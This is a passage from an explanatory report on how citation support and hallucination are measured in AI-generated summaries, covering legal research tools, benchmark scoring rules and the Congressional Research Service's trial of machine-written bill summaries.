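Small changes in the definitions can change the scores a lot. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same GPT-3.5 answers under two definitions. Precision was about 40% under ALCE's definition and 72% under a revised one, while recall barely changed. *ALiiCE* (2024) points out that the drop-one test can reject a reasonable citation that supports one part of a sentence. Suppose a sentence in a summary gives both the 30-day deadline and the start date, and cites a committee report that states both and section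 9 of the bill, which supports only the date. The test would mark the citation to the bill as superfluous because the report alone supports the whole sentence.

### Model judges and the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes a move from entailment models to model judges, and from scoring whole sentences to scoring single claims. Entailment models are still in use because they are cheap to run. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) cites earlier work in which small entailment models matched large model judges at a fraction of the cost.

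The largest comparison of a model judge with human graders comes from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations backed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports about 11,000 human grades of full, partial or no support, covering 45 sets of system answers. GPT-4o graded the same sentences and passages, and matched the human grade exactly 56% of the time. The match rose to 72% when people could see the model's grade before giving their own, though some of that rise may be due to people deferring to the model.

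GPT-4o was more lenient than the human graders. It graded 18% of the sentences as unsupported, while people working from scratch graded 35% that way. But the human grades were not a firm standard either. When another person regraded a sample of 537 pairs, the new grades agreed more with GPT-4o's (0.27, corrected for chance) than with the original human grades (0.07), though both figures are low. GPT-4o was much better at ranking systems than at grading single sentences, and its ranking correlated with the human one at above 0.79. A legislature could therefore make some use of such a judge when choosing between two products, but a staffer checking one sentence about a bill has less reason to trust it.

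In these scores, partial support earns half a point. If graders applied that rule to every citation in the five-sentence summary above, recall would rise from 0.80 to 0.90 and precision from 0.67 to 0.75, because section 4 does support "within 30 days". The 2025 edition kept the three grades and, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), used both NIST's human assessors and an open model, GPT-OSS 120B. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) describes a benchmark of scientific questions that gives a partly supporting citation full marks for precision and averages precision over claims. Under those rules, the same five sentences would score 0.80 for recall and 0.90 for precision. A reader can therefore learn little from a vendor's claim of "90% citation precision" without knowing the scoring rule.

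Newer benchmarks test "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports with links. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. For each citation, they recorded whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The commercial models' links worked at least 94% of the time and led to relevant pages at least 80% of the time, but the pages supported the facts for only 39% to 77% of citations. When the researchers allowed more searching by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

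These numbers may somewhat understate how often citations support the text. The program compared each sentence with one page at a time, so a sentence that needed two pages could fail on both. It also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Other benchmarks give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports citation accuracy of 78% to 94% on one set of 100 research tasks, and a best citation-quality score of 65% on another set from real use. The results of Onweller and colleagues still show that a working, relevant link is weak evidence of support, since the scores for working links and relevance barely changed while support fell sharply.

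Developers also use such scores to improve systems, which makes the scores less informative. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) includes a version of citation recall in the reward used to train a model. Gao and colleagues saw a similar effect on a small scale when they had a system write four answers and keep the one with the best automatic recall. On one dataset, the chosen answers scored 83.9% automatically and 79.3% with human graders, whereas the two scores for ordinary answers were within a point of each other. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) reports automatic support scores of 0.97 to 0.99 for systems that filtered citations much as the grader did, while human graders on another task gave related systems 0.59 to 0.80.

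### Agreement with experts on legal text

Legal citations need a stricter check than web links. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal research reports, checks whether the cited law or case exists, whether the report describes it faithfully and whether it applies to the claim at hand. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) has a model judge identify the legal issue and the rule in the cited text before deciding whether the citation is on point. The judge is instructed to treat an ambiguous or indirect reference as a sign that it is not.

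*GANDR* (2026) provides the most relevant evidence on whether such judges can be trusted. The system splits legal answers into single claims and checks each one against its citation. Two annotators with legal training graded the same claims without seeing the system's verdicts. The checker caught 87.5% of the claims that they would have questioned, and they agreed with 80.2% of its flags. Both annotators were collaborators on the project, which may have biased them in its favor. They also graded only the claims that the system had extracted, so the test could not detect claims lost in the splitting. The system was also weak on claims that something is absent, such as "The bill provides no new funding" in a bill summary, because no single passage can prove them.

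Other legal tests are less encouraging. *AppellateGen* (2026), a benchmark of appeal judgments, had four legal experts review 50 cases that a model judge had also graded. The experts' and model's grades had a correlation of 0.77 for consistency of the verdict but only 0.45 for consistency of the facts, the lowest of the four qualities graded. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared several model judges with one expert on 30 documents about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Most of the model judges reached only "fair" agreement with the expert, between 0.2 and 0.4, and they often disagreed with one another about the same document. These figures are uncertain because the sample was small.

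Crowd workers are a risky alternative. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two model judges agreed with experts more closely than crowd workers did on a summary's coherence, consistency and relevance. The margins were 0.41 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Graders do worst on subtle errors and on long sources. Bao and colleagues also tested automatic detectors on their benchmark, and the best reached a balanced accuracy of 58%, where guessing would score 50%. They had picked summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, so the figure applies only to hard cases. In *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025) used book chapters averaging about 5,100 tokens, or word pieces, and had a model invent or reverse one sentence in half of the chapter summaries. GPT-4o mini, reading the chapter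 and the summary, scored 57%. A method that split the summary into claims scored 54%, and a small model trained for the task scored 67%. Newer models may do better, but many bills are longer than those chapters.

### Averages and whole summaries

A recall of 0.95 sounds high. But if each sentence independently has a 95% chance of full support, the chance that all 20 sentences of a summary have it is

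$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

So about 64 of every 100 such summaries would contain at least one sentence that its citations don't fully support. Real errors probably cluster, because one missed definition can cause errors in several sentences. If so, more summaries would have no unsupported sentences, and the faulty ones would have more of them on average.

People who label a summary as a whole seem to overlook this difference. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, August 2026) examined four sets of summaries in which each summary had a single label, "faithful" or "unfaithful". By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful, but the researchers suspected that annotators accept a summary when most of it is right.

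None of the four sets had labels for individual sentences, so the researchers had five open models judge every sentence. They combined the sentence scores in two ways. The minimum gives a summary 0 if any sentence fails, as the definition requires, and the mean gives the share of sentences that pass. For a 20-sentence summary with one error, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.95. If annotators had followed the definition, their labels should have tracked the minimum more closely than the mean.

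On two of the four sets, the mean correlated better with the labels than the minimum did for all five judges. On HaluEval, the largest set, with 20,000 examples, the biggest judge's scores correlated with the labels at 0.47 using the mean and 0.39 using the minimum. The evidence was weaker on the other two sets, where the mean correlated better for three of the five judges.

Errors by the judges could produce the same pattern, because one mistaken flag lowers the minimum to 0 but barely changes the mean. The researchers therefore calculated how often a judge would have to be wrong to produce it. The thresholds were 17.5% and 32.2% of sentences on two sets, and on the other two no error rate below 50% would be enough. They labeled 492 sentences by hand and found that every judge's error rate was below its threshold, although the worst judge was wrong on 28.6% of sentences in one set.

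The researchers also looked for errors directly in summaries labeled faithful. Depending on the set, between 2% and 40% of these had at least one sentence that all five judges rejected. The researchers read up to 25 of these summaries from each set and confirmed 61 of the 78 rejected sentences as unfaithful. Some were website boilerplate that had leaked into a summary, which is less serious than an invented fact. The sample was small and the researchers checked it themselves, but the confirmed errors make it unlikely that the judges' mistakes explain the whole effect.

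The finding also weakens the evidence for automatic graders. Researchers often rank graders by their agreement with whole-summary labels, so a grader can rank well by being as lenient as the annotators. Anyone testing summaries of bills should collect a label for each sentence and count a summary as sound only if every sentence passes.

### What a flag is worth

A legislature might run a checker over its summaries and have staff read only the flagged sentences. Suppose 5% of sentences are wrong, and the checker catches 85% of the wrong ones but also flags 10% of the good ones. For 100 summaries of 20 sentences each, the result would be:

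| | Wrong | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 190 | 275 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 1,710 | 1,725 |
| Total | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

Only 85 of the 275 flags are right, or about 31%, because good sentences outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1. Staff who find that about two in three flags are false may stop taking them seriously. The checker would still save work, because staff could find 85 of the 100 errors by reading 275 sentences instead of 2,000. If they corrected those 85, and the remaining errors occurred independently, about 86% of the summaries would be free of errors, up from 36%.

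The rate of false alarms matters most here. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about limited staff time and compares error detectors at false-alarm rates from 1% to 15%. In the example above, 82% of flags would be correct at a 1% rate, but only 23% at a 15% rate. The share of correct flags also depends on how common faulty claims are in the material, so the 80.2% in *GANDR* may not carry over to bill summaries. If 5% of sentences were wrong, a checker that caught as many errors as *GANDR* did could wrongly flag no more than about 1% of good sentences to reach that figure.

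### What citation scores miss in a bill

Applying these scores to bills is an inference, and the structure of a bill gives several reasons to expect trouble.

Support in a bill is often spread over several sections, and the accurate sentence about the Rural Water bill's deadline needed four citations. In the TREC 2024 test, graders saw only the first passage cited for each sentence, to save money. Under that rule, the accurate sentence would earn partial support at best, while a vaguer sentence with one citation could earn full support. ALCE is fairer because it joins the cited passages before checking support, but *ALiiCE* found that the joined text can be too long for the entailment model, causing errors. Four long sections of a real bill could easily exceed the model's limit.

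A sentence can also pass even though a condition elsewhere in the bill makes it inaccurate. If a summary states the 30-day duty without citing section 9, the grader never receives the condition about money. Better instructions help only in part. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs its judge to preserve every condition, date and qualification, and to grade a source that supports one component of a claim as partial support. A judge with those instructions should reject "every application", but it could not apply a condition that is missing from the passages it reads. A person applying the "according to" test with the whole bill at hand could catch the problem, but would need much more time.

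Claims that depend on a single word are also difficult to grade. Two sentences can be identical except that one has "may" and the other "shall", and section 4 contains both words. To grade a claim about that section, a model has to carry out the edit and work out which words remain. Detectors did poorly on hard general cases, so it would be unwise to assume that they handle this well.

A summary of a hearing can report a statement accurately but attribute it to the wrong speaker. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) describes a system that adds a second check whenever a claim contains a phrase such as "said" or "according to", in which a model must confirm that the cited passages establish who said what, and when. Summaries of debates can also be unbalanced, so *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) compares the arguments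 in a summary with those in the debate.

Omissions don't lower citation scores. Deleting the false sentence, the superfluous citation and the sentence about section 9 from the five-sentence summary above brings both recall and precision to 1.0, although the summary loses the start date and the condition about money. Gao and colleagues found the same weakness when they used the top search result, or just its first two sentences, as an answer that cited itself. Both kinds of answer got nearly perfect citation scores. Only ALCE's separate measures of fluency and of how much of the expected answer the text covered revealed the problem.

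### Scores against a reference summary

A grader measuring coverage needs an account of what a summary should contain, and for federal bills the CRS summary is an obvious choice. Many tests therefore compare a model's summary with a human one. The older measures count shared words and phrases. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) reports that such counts correlate poorly with human judgments of factual accuracy. For example, the incorrect sentence "The Administrator may decide an application from a small system within 30 days" shares 12 of its 13 words with the correct version. Measures that compare meanings as lists of numbers recognize synonyms, but they can rate two sentences as close because they cover the same subject. Malin and colleagues found that language models used as judges usually agree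 best with people's judgments.

Even with a better grader, comparing a summary with a reference doesn't establish whether the source supports it. Rashkin and colleagues applied their test to human-written reference summaries of news stories and found that the articles fully supported only 54.1% of them. Summaries from three models scored between 87% and 99%, so a model that imitated the references perfectly would have become less faithful. CRS analysts work from the text of the bill, so their summaries are probably much more faithful than the news references, but the summaries also leave things out.

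Researchers still score bill summaries by comparing them with reference summaries. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, includes tests on 3,269 federal and 1,237 California bills from BillSum. A model judge grades each summary against the reference for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and hallucination. This can reveal omissions that citation scores would miss, provided the reference covers the omitted point. But if the reference left out section 9 of the Rural Water bill, a judge relying on it could mark a correct sentence about appropriations as invented. And if the reference described the bill as introduced, a faithful summary of the committee substitute would lose marks for giving the substitute's 60-day deadline.

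## Error rates of legal research tools that retrieve and cite

Researchers have tested AI legal research tools more often than AI summaries of bills. These tools use RAG, searching databases of cases and statutes and linking their answers to what they find. In 2023 and 2024, some vendors advertised their tools as free of "hallucinations", a loose term for false or invented output. LexisNexis, which dominates US legal research along with Thomson Reuters, promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

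### The Stanford study of 2024

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, posted in 2024 and published in a journal a year later. They put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and GPT-4, which had no search tool. They collected the answers between March and May 2024, so the rates describe the products as they were more than two years ago.

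The researchers registered their questions publicly before the test, so they could not later pick the ones that made the products fail. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Another 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

Team members with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. They marked an answer correct if it was accurate and relevant, and incorrect if it contained anything false. They then checked the citations in the correct answers. For example, "The Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage" is correct. The answer is "grounded" if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right, "ungrounded" if it has no citation, and "misgrounded" if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about police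 questioning.

In the study, an answer counts as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, accurate if it is correct and grounded, and incomplete if the tool refuses to answer or cites nothing for its main points.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

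GPT-4 hallucinated in 43% of its answers, according to the legal research site LLRX in *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate largely because it answered so few questions. When incomplete answers are excluded, about 21% of Lexis+ AI's answers were hallucinated, compared with nearly half for each Thomson Reuters product. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave them more chances to contain an error.

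The last column counts false statements with no citation as well as bad citations. "Grounded" is stricter than "supported" in one respect, because the study counts an answer as hallucinated if it accurately reports a case that a later court has overruled, even though the passage supports the claim. A fourth person regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time (0.77 when corrected for chance).

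### Real sources cited for things they do not say

A quick check would miss many of the errors because the cited source exists and is on topic. For example, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorized camping on state land a misdemeanor, and cited *Byrd v. State*. That case discusses the law, but the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in the same decision.

Westlaw's tool generated a claim that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognized players' intellectual property rights in a computer game. In the cited passage, the court was describing an announcement by the defendant, the game's maker. A hearing summary could similarly present a witness's account of someone else's position as the witness's own.

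Ask Practical Law AI omitted a limit from a federal rule it cited. It answered that courts could in theory admit a dying person's statement as evidence in any case that met certain conditions, but the rule allows this only in homicide prosecutions and civil cases. A bill summary would make a similar mistake if it said "every application" when the provision covers only small water systems.

Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the team's summary of the study, argues that misgrounded answers may be more harmful than invented cases. A lawyer can expose an invented case by searching for it, but finding a misgrounded citation requires reading the source and comparing it with the claim.

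The researchers also looked for the causes of hallucinations by comparing each answer with the documents that the tool had retrieved. Failure to find the best sources contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, 34% of Ask Practical Law AI's and 20% of Westlaw's. Errors in reasoning about the text contributed to 28%, 49% and 61%, in the same order. A hallucination could have more than one cause. The researchers could see which documents a tool had retrieved, but not which parts the model received.

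Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues (2024) suspected that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, it removed the citation but kept the claim, which made unreliable statements harder to check.

### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI searches a library of how-to guides and was never meant for general legal research. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool (LawSites, *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*, 2024). Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the researchers added the Westlaw results about a week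 after the first release. The Westlaw tool gave about twice as many accurate answers and about twice as many hallucinated ones as Ask Practical Law AI.

Mike Dahn, who headed Westlaw's product management, responded in a post for Thomson Reuters that the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests on customers' typical questions, with two lawyers grading each answer. He added that the study included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they chose hard questions and did not estimate an error rate for everyday use, which would require data that only the vendors have. Both figures could therefore be right, but outsiders cannot check the company's figure.

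LexisNexis objected to the definition of hallucination. In a statement published in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), it said its promise covered "linked" citations, meaning references that a user can open and review. Magesh and colleagues argue that this standard is too weak, since a tool could meet it by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. LexisNexis also pointed out that it upgraded its product in late April 2024, after the test. This objection is fair, and the 17% rate does not apply to the upgraded version.

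### Later tests

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three smaller legal products and ChatGPT in July 2025 on 200 questions that law firms helped write. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them. The legal products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. On a separate score for citing relevant and valid sources, the legal products averaged 6 points more than ChatGPT. Overall, the four products scored 74% to 78%, and lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%.

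The Vals AI results are more encouraging than Stanford's, but the two sets of scores are not comparable. Vals AI gave partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that 20% of answers were wrong. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one participant was a Vals AI customer.

Ho and three other Stanford researchers later tested newer LexisNexis and Westlaw tools on statutes in *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance laws. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's survey tool scored 58% and Lexis+ AI scored 64%. Westlaw's tool gave too many "yes" answers. For example, its answer was wrong when it listed Alaska as able to recover overpaid food stamps from unemployment benefits, and it cited unrelated sections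 of the state's law. Lexis+ AI gave too few "yes" answers and found only 29% of the provisions it should have. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters of input, so the researchers had to cut much of the context from its questions.

STARA, a research system that some of the same team had built, scored 83%. It keeps each provision's place in the code and adds the relevant definitions and cross-references. The answer key came from a survey by US Department of Labor attorneys, and many of STARA's apparent errors were provisions the attorneys had missed. The researchers corrected for this, which raised STARA's score to 92%, but they did not make the same correction for the commercial tools, so 83% is the fairer figure to compare with those tools' scores.

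*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) offers a closer parallel to a bill because each set of questions concerned a single body of legislation. One set covered the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and the other covered a civil code in French. The 317 questions came from *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). The researchers evaluated eight systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four models, and split every answer into individual claims.

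Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the system and the law. GPT-5 with keyword search did best. On the GDPR, only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, but its answers averaged about 18 claims, so 20% of them contained at least one unsupported claim. If errors occurred independently, about 24% of answers would contain one, so the errors clustered only slightly. The study also reports rates for claims that the evidence contradicts. These rates are hard to interpret because several of those for the civil code are higher than the rates for all unsupported claims, which should include contradicted ones.

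### How much supplying the text helps

The Stanford study cannot isolate the effect of retrieval, because the products may have differed from GPT-4 in other ways. A study of Japanese bar exam answers comes closer to isolating it, since it ran the same models with and without the relevant statutes.

Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, tested three models on 21 essay questions, giving them each question alone, with sample answers to other questions, and with both sample answers and statutes that a legally trained researcher had chosen. A law school graduate checked every mention of a law or precedent in the 189 answers. A mention counted as hallucinated if its name or number did not match any real law or precedent, or if the quoted content contradicted the source. The table gives the share of mentions that were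 hallucinated.

| Model | Question only | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.7% | 30.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.6% | 17.6% | 5.1% |

Across the three models, adding the statutes to the sample answers cut the rate of false references from 24% to 15%. Claude 3 Opus improved most, from 53 false references to 18. GPT-4o's false references rose from 16 to 17, and its rate fell only because it cited more law.

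The remaining errors may be partly due to the researchers supplying statutes but no precedents. Over the whole study, 66.9% of references to precedents were hallucinated (295 of 441), compared with 14.8% of references to laws (381 of 2,575). The table combines the two kinds of reference, so the effect of supplying statutes on references to statutes alone is unknown.

Comments from the law faculty who graded the essays suggest that the statutes helped more with citation than with reasoning. Complaints about missing or wrong statutes fell from 11 of 32 answers with comments to 6 of 36. Complaints that an answer applied the law poorly to the facts barely changed, from 10 of 32 to 10 of 36.

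*Legal-DC*, the Chinese benchmark by Li and colleagues, also compares answers with and without the source text. It has 2,475 questions about 480 business laws and regulations. A language model drafted questions, which annotators selected, corrected or replaced. The annotators also marked the provisions that contained the answers. About 65% of the questions ask for the main points of a longer provision, so the task resembles summarizing a section of a bill.

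Qwen3-max's answers scored 45.3% for precision with no documents and 59.6% with the researchers' retrieval system, which found the right passage for 78% of the questions. Precision reached 65.6% when the system also checked its draft against the passages and searched again if necessary. With retrieval alone, DeepSeek-V3.2's precision rose from 40.2% to 57.9%. When the search missed the right provision, models could still write a fluent answer from irrelevant text.

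These scores are a poor measure of small errors in legal wording. The benchmark counts an answer as accurate if it shares enough wording with the reference answer, so an answer with "may" in place of "shall" could easily pass. The system with Qwen3-max scored between 76% and 78% on this measure, depending on the type of question. A model judge gave it 81 out of 100, but the judge was also Qwen3-max. The judge's scores did correlate closely with human ratings on a sample of the answers (0.87).

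### Applying these rates to bills

None of these studies tested pending bills, so any error rate for bill summaries drawn from them is an inference.

The main reason to expect fewer errors is that a single bill is a small, closed source. A system can often give the model the whole bill instead of searching for passages, and there are no conflicting court decisions to choose between. Avoiding the search could matter a lot, because the choice of search model affected results more than anything else in *Legal RAG Bench* (2026), a set of 100 questions about a guide to jury directions in criminal trials in Victoria, Australia.

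The Stanford figures give a rough estimate of how many errors would remain if search never failed. Multiplying each product's hallucination rate by the share of its hallucinations that involved reasoning errors gives about 5% of all answers for Lexis+ AI, 8% for Ask Practical Law AI and 20% for Westlaw. Some of those hallucinations also had other causes, and the test used hard case-law questions, so these numbers only suggest that reasoning errors could remain common even with perfect retrieval.

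Bills could also be harder for these tools than enacted statutes and published cases, which are more stable and better indexed. A bill's text can change at each stage, and outdated versions carry no warning comparable to the flags legal databases put on overruled cases. Models' training data also includes much of the settled law, but it can't include bills introduced after the data was collected.

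Even low error rates add up over a whole summary. In the best system that Das and colleagues tested, 1.2% of claims on the civil code and 1.5% of claims on the GDPR were unsupported. At those rates, if errors were independent, between 21% and 26% of summaries with 20 claims would contain at least one unsupported claim. Newer models may do better, but an obscure bill that mostly amends another act could produce more errors than the GDPR, which commentators have explained for years.

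How a question is written may also affect error rates. Das and colleagues found that questions written from a legal expert's point of view generally led to fewer unsupported claims than those written from an official's or ordinary citizen's. False premises produced high error rates on questions that lawyers had drafted by hand. The Stanford study instead found its highest accuracy on false-premise questions, but it had only 22 of them and counted some refusals as correct. The water manager's question about the Rural Water bill has a false premise because it wrongly assumes that the bill sets a deadline for a town of 5,000 people.

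## Summaries of bills and amendments

The most direct evidence on machine-written bill summaries comes from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), whose employees graded about 3,000 of them against the standard for its own published summaries. Karen Donfried, the director of CRS, told the Committee on House Administration on June 25, 2026, that fewer than 3% passed. CRS has released few details of the trial, so the result is limited evidence about accuracy.

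### The CRS trial

A 1970 law requires CRS to summarize bills that reach the floor, and CRS tries to summarize the rest. First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match* reports that twelve analysts write the summaries and cannot keep up. CRS produced 6,500 summaries in fiscal year 2024, according to First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*. If twelve analysts wrote them, each wrote an average of about 540, or roughly two per working day.

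FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries* reports that Robert Newlen, then interim director of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), told a House panel in March 2024 that CRS was looking at a process to develop five models that would help with summaries. Politico Pro, a subscription news service, had announced AI-generated bill summaries that January, but the article quotes Newlen as saying that the examples CRS reviewed "did not pass the test". In a July report, the Committee on House Administration (2024) still urged the Library of Congress to give bill summaries priority among its uses of AI, while noting that many of the Library's AI experiments needed more work.

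CRS tested six products built on language models, using about 1,000 bills. Not every product summarized every bill, and the 3,000 summaries averaged about three per bill. Fewer than about 90 of them met CRS's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity.

Accounts of the hearing differ on when the trial took place. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) and Legis1 both describe two years of testing. But according to First Branch Forecast, Donfried's written statement placed the tests in fiscal year 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024). The newsletter uses "two years" for the period over which the products were released. The date in the written statement is more precise and so probably more reliable. If it is correct, all of the models were at least 21 months old when Donfried presented the result.

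### What the pass rate leaves open

A summary had to meet all four standards, so the pass rate doesn't measure accuracy alone. A dull or badly organized summary could fail without misstating anything. Legis1 obscured this when it opened its report by stating that less than 3% of the summaries had met CRS's "accuracy standards", although it listed all four standards further down.

The share of accurate summaries could be almost anything above 3%. If the same share of summaries met each of the four standards, and meeting one had no bearing on meeting another, that share would be about 42%, since 0.42⁴ is about 0.03. It could also be that 90% of the summaries were accurate and nearly all of those failed on relevance or coherence.

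Grading whole summaries lowers the pass rate further. If seven in ten sentences were acceptable and errors were independent, every sentence would be acceptable in only about 3% of ten-sentence summaries. Drafts with that many errors would be far from publishable, but an analyst might still save time by correcting them. CRS's result doesn't show whether the typical failure needed one changed word or a complete rewrite.

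The accounts of the hearing do not name the six products, give the prompts or break down the failures by type of error. First Branch Forecast learned only that CRS had used free versions of popular platforms. Free versions may have limited how much of a long bill the models could process. The accounts also give no pass rate for analysts' own first drafts, which would show how demanding the standard is.

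It is also unclear whether the products received the existing law along with each bill. Donfried told the committee that a CRS summary has to explain both what a bill does and how it would change the law. A product that received only a strike-and-insert bill would have had to generate the old statute from its training data or by guessing. Some failures could therefore be due to missing input, which a better model would not fix.

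After the hearing, Nick Wagner of Learning Journey AI ran his own test and found very high accuracy at low cost for all the models mentioned, according to First Branch Forecast's *Pulling Threads*. His result suggests that CRS's 3% figure is a poor guide to models in use now. It doesn't refute that figure, because Wagner probably used newer models and did not have CRS's employees as graders. Neither test, as reported, covered citations, so neither shows how often a section number in a machine-written summary supports the sentence before it.

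### From whole summaries to single steps

CRS responded by dividing the work into steps and looking for ones a model could do. In excerpts published by the Committee on House Administration, Donfried gave the example of identifying which bills are going to the floor, so that analysts can start on those. In her written statement, she described seven such uses and said CRS would need money for an AI platform in fiscal 2027 to achieve the gains.

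Sorting bills is much safer than summarizing them. If the tool picks the wrong bill, an analyst may lose time, but no false sentence reaches the reader. However, CRS may need less help with floor bills than with others. It already summarizes about 97% of floor bills, according to Citizen Portal's *CRS seeks $3.5 million to modernize tools and use AI* (2026). That article is machine-written and wrongly calls the full committee a subcommittee, so its figure is tentative. But FedScoop reports that Donfried also said CRS mostly needed help with bills that never reach the floor. A sorting tool would help with those only indirectly, by freeing analysts' time.

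CRS also has software that finds bills with similar text. The Congressional Data Coalition's *Congressional Data Task Force Recap* (2026) describes a June demonstration of the new version, which covers bills back to the 113th Congress (2013–2014) and shows matches side by side. Members often reintroduce bills that failed, so an analyst could start from a summary of the earlier bill that CRS has already checked. The analyst would still need to look for small changes, such as "may" to "shall", even in bills that match almost perfectly.

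CRS asked for $1.6 million a year for five specialist staff and more capable, confidential models. The Library separately asked for $5.4 million for a central AI platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). Donfried said that if the Library received that funding, CRS could train a model on legislative data, which would prepare it to produce bill summaries.

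CRS also planned a 12-month comparison of ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot in fiscal 2027 (which began in October 2026). That comparison would be much more informative than the earlier trial if it reported separate results for accuracy and the other three standards. Congressional offices are also using models on their own to draft bills and summarize amendments. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes the bill drafting. One amendment summary reached the House Rules Committee with the words "Claude responded" still in it.

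### Errors peculiar to bills

Companies that track bills have described some of the errors that CRS did not break down. *Summarizing Bills with Generative AI* (2023) describes the first attempts of one such company, Plural Policy. The company's policy experts reviewed model summaries of bills, including three from Minnesota on a Juneteenth holiday, conversion therapy and the taxation of Social Security benefits. Some summaries were good, but in others the model confused the existing statute with the bill's changes to it.

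The company found that models given a bill's full text often failed to distinguish current law from proposed law, while models given only the changes lacked the context to interpret them. For example, raising a minimum wage from $12 to $15 may change a single character, which doesn't by itself show that the change concerns wages.

The Rural Water bill would cause the same difficulty. Section 4 alone doesn't show what the new deadline is for. A copy of section 12(c) as amended gives the new rule, but it doesn't show that the Administrator can already decide these applications and that the bill would add a duty to do so. To describe the change, a model needs both the old and new versions of section 12(c), clearly labeled. CRS analysts can see both in the House's Comparative Print Suite.

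The table gives an example of each error and the kind of evidence for it. In the second example, the bill also has a section 7, which reads, "There is authorized to be appropriated $20 million to carry out this Act." In the last, an amendment would replace "30 days" in section 4 with "60 days".

| Error | Faulty summary | What is wrong | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "May" and "shall" confused | "The Administrator could decide small systems' applications within 30 days." | The bill would make the decision a duty. | Inferred from how bills are written |
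| Authorization taken for appropriation | "The bill provides $20 million for rural water." | Section 7 only permits a later decision to provide the money. | Inferred from how bills are written |
| Current law reported as the bill's change | "The bill would allow the Administrator to decide small systems' applications." | The Administrator can already do this. | Reported by practitioners (Plural Policy), without a count |
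| Lost limit, exception or date | "Water systems would get a decision within 30 days." | The definition, the start date and the condition about money are missing. | Counted in a related task: searches of Danish and Polish statutes |
| Amendment read without its base text | "The amendment would give the Administrator longer to decide than the law now allows." | It would lengthen the bill's deadline, but 60 days is still shorter than the current 90. | Reported by practitioners (Plural Policy) for bills, without a count |

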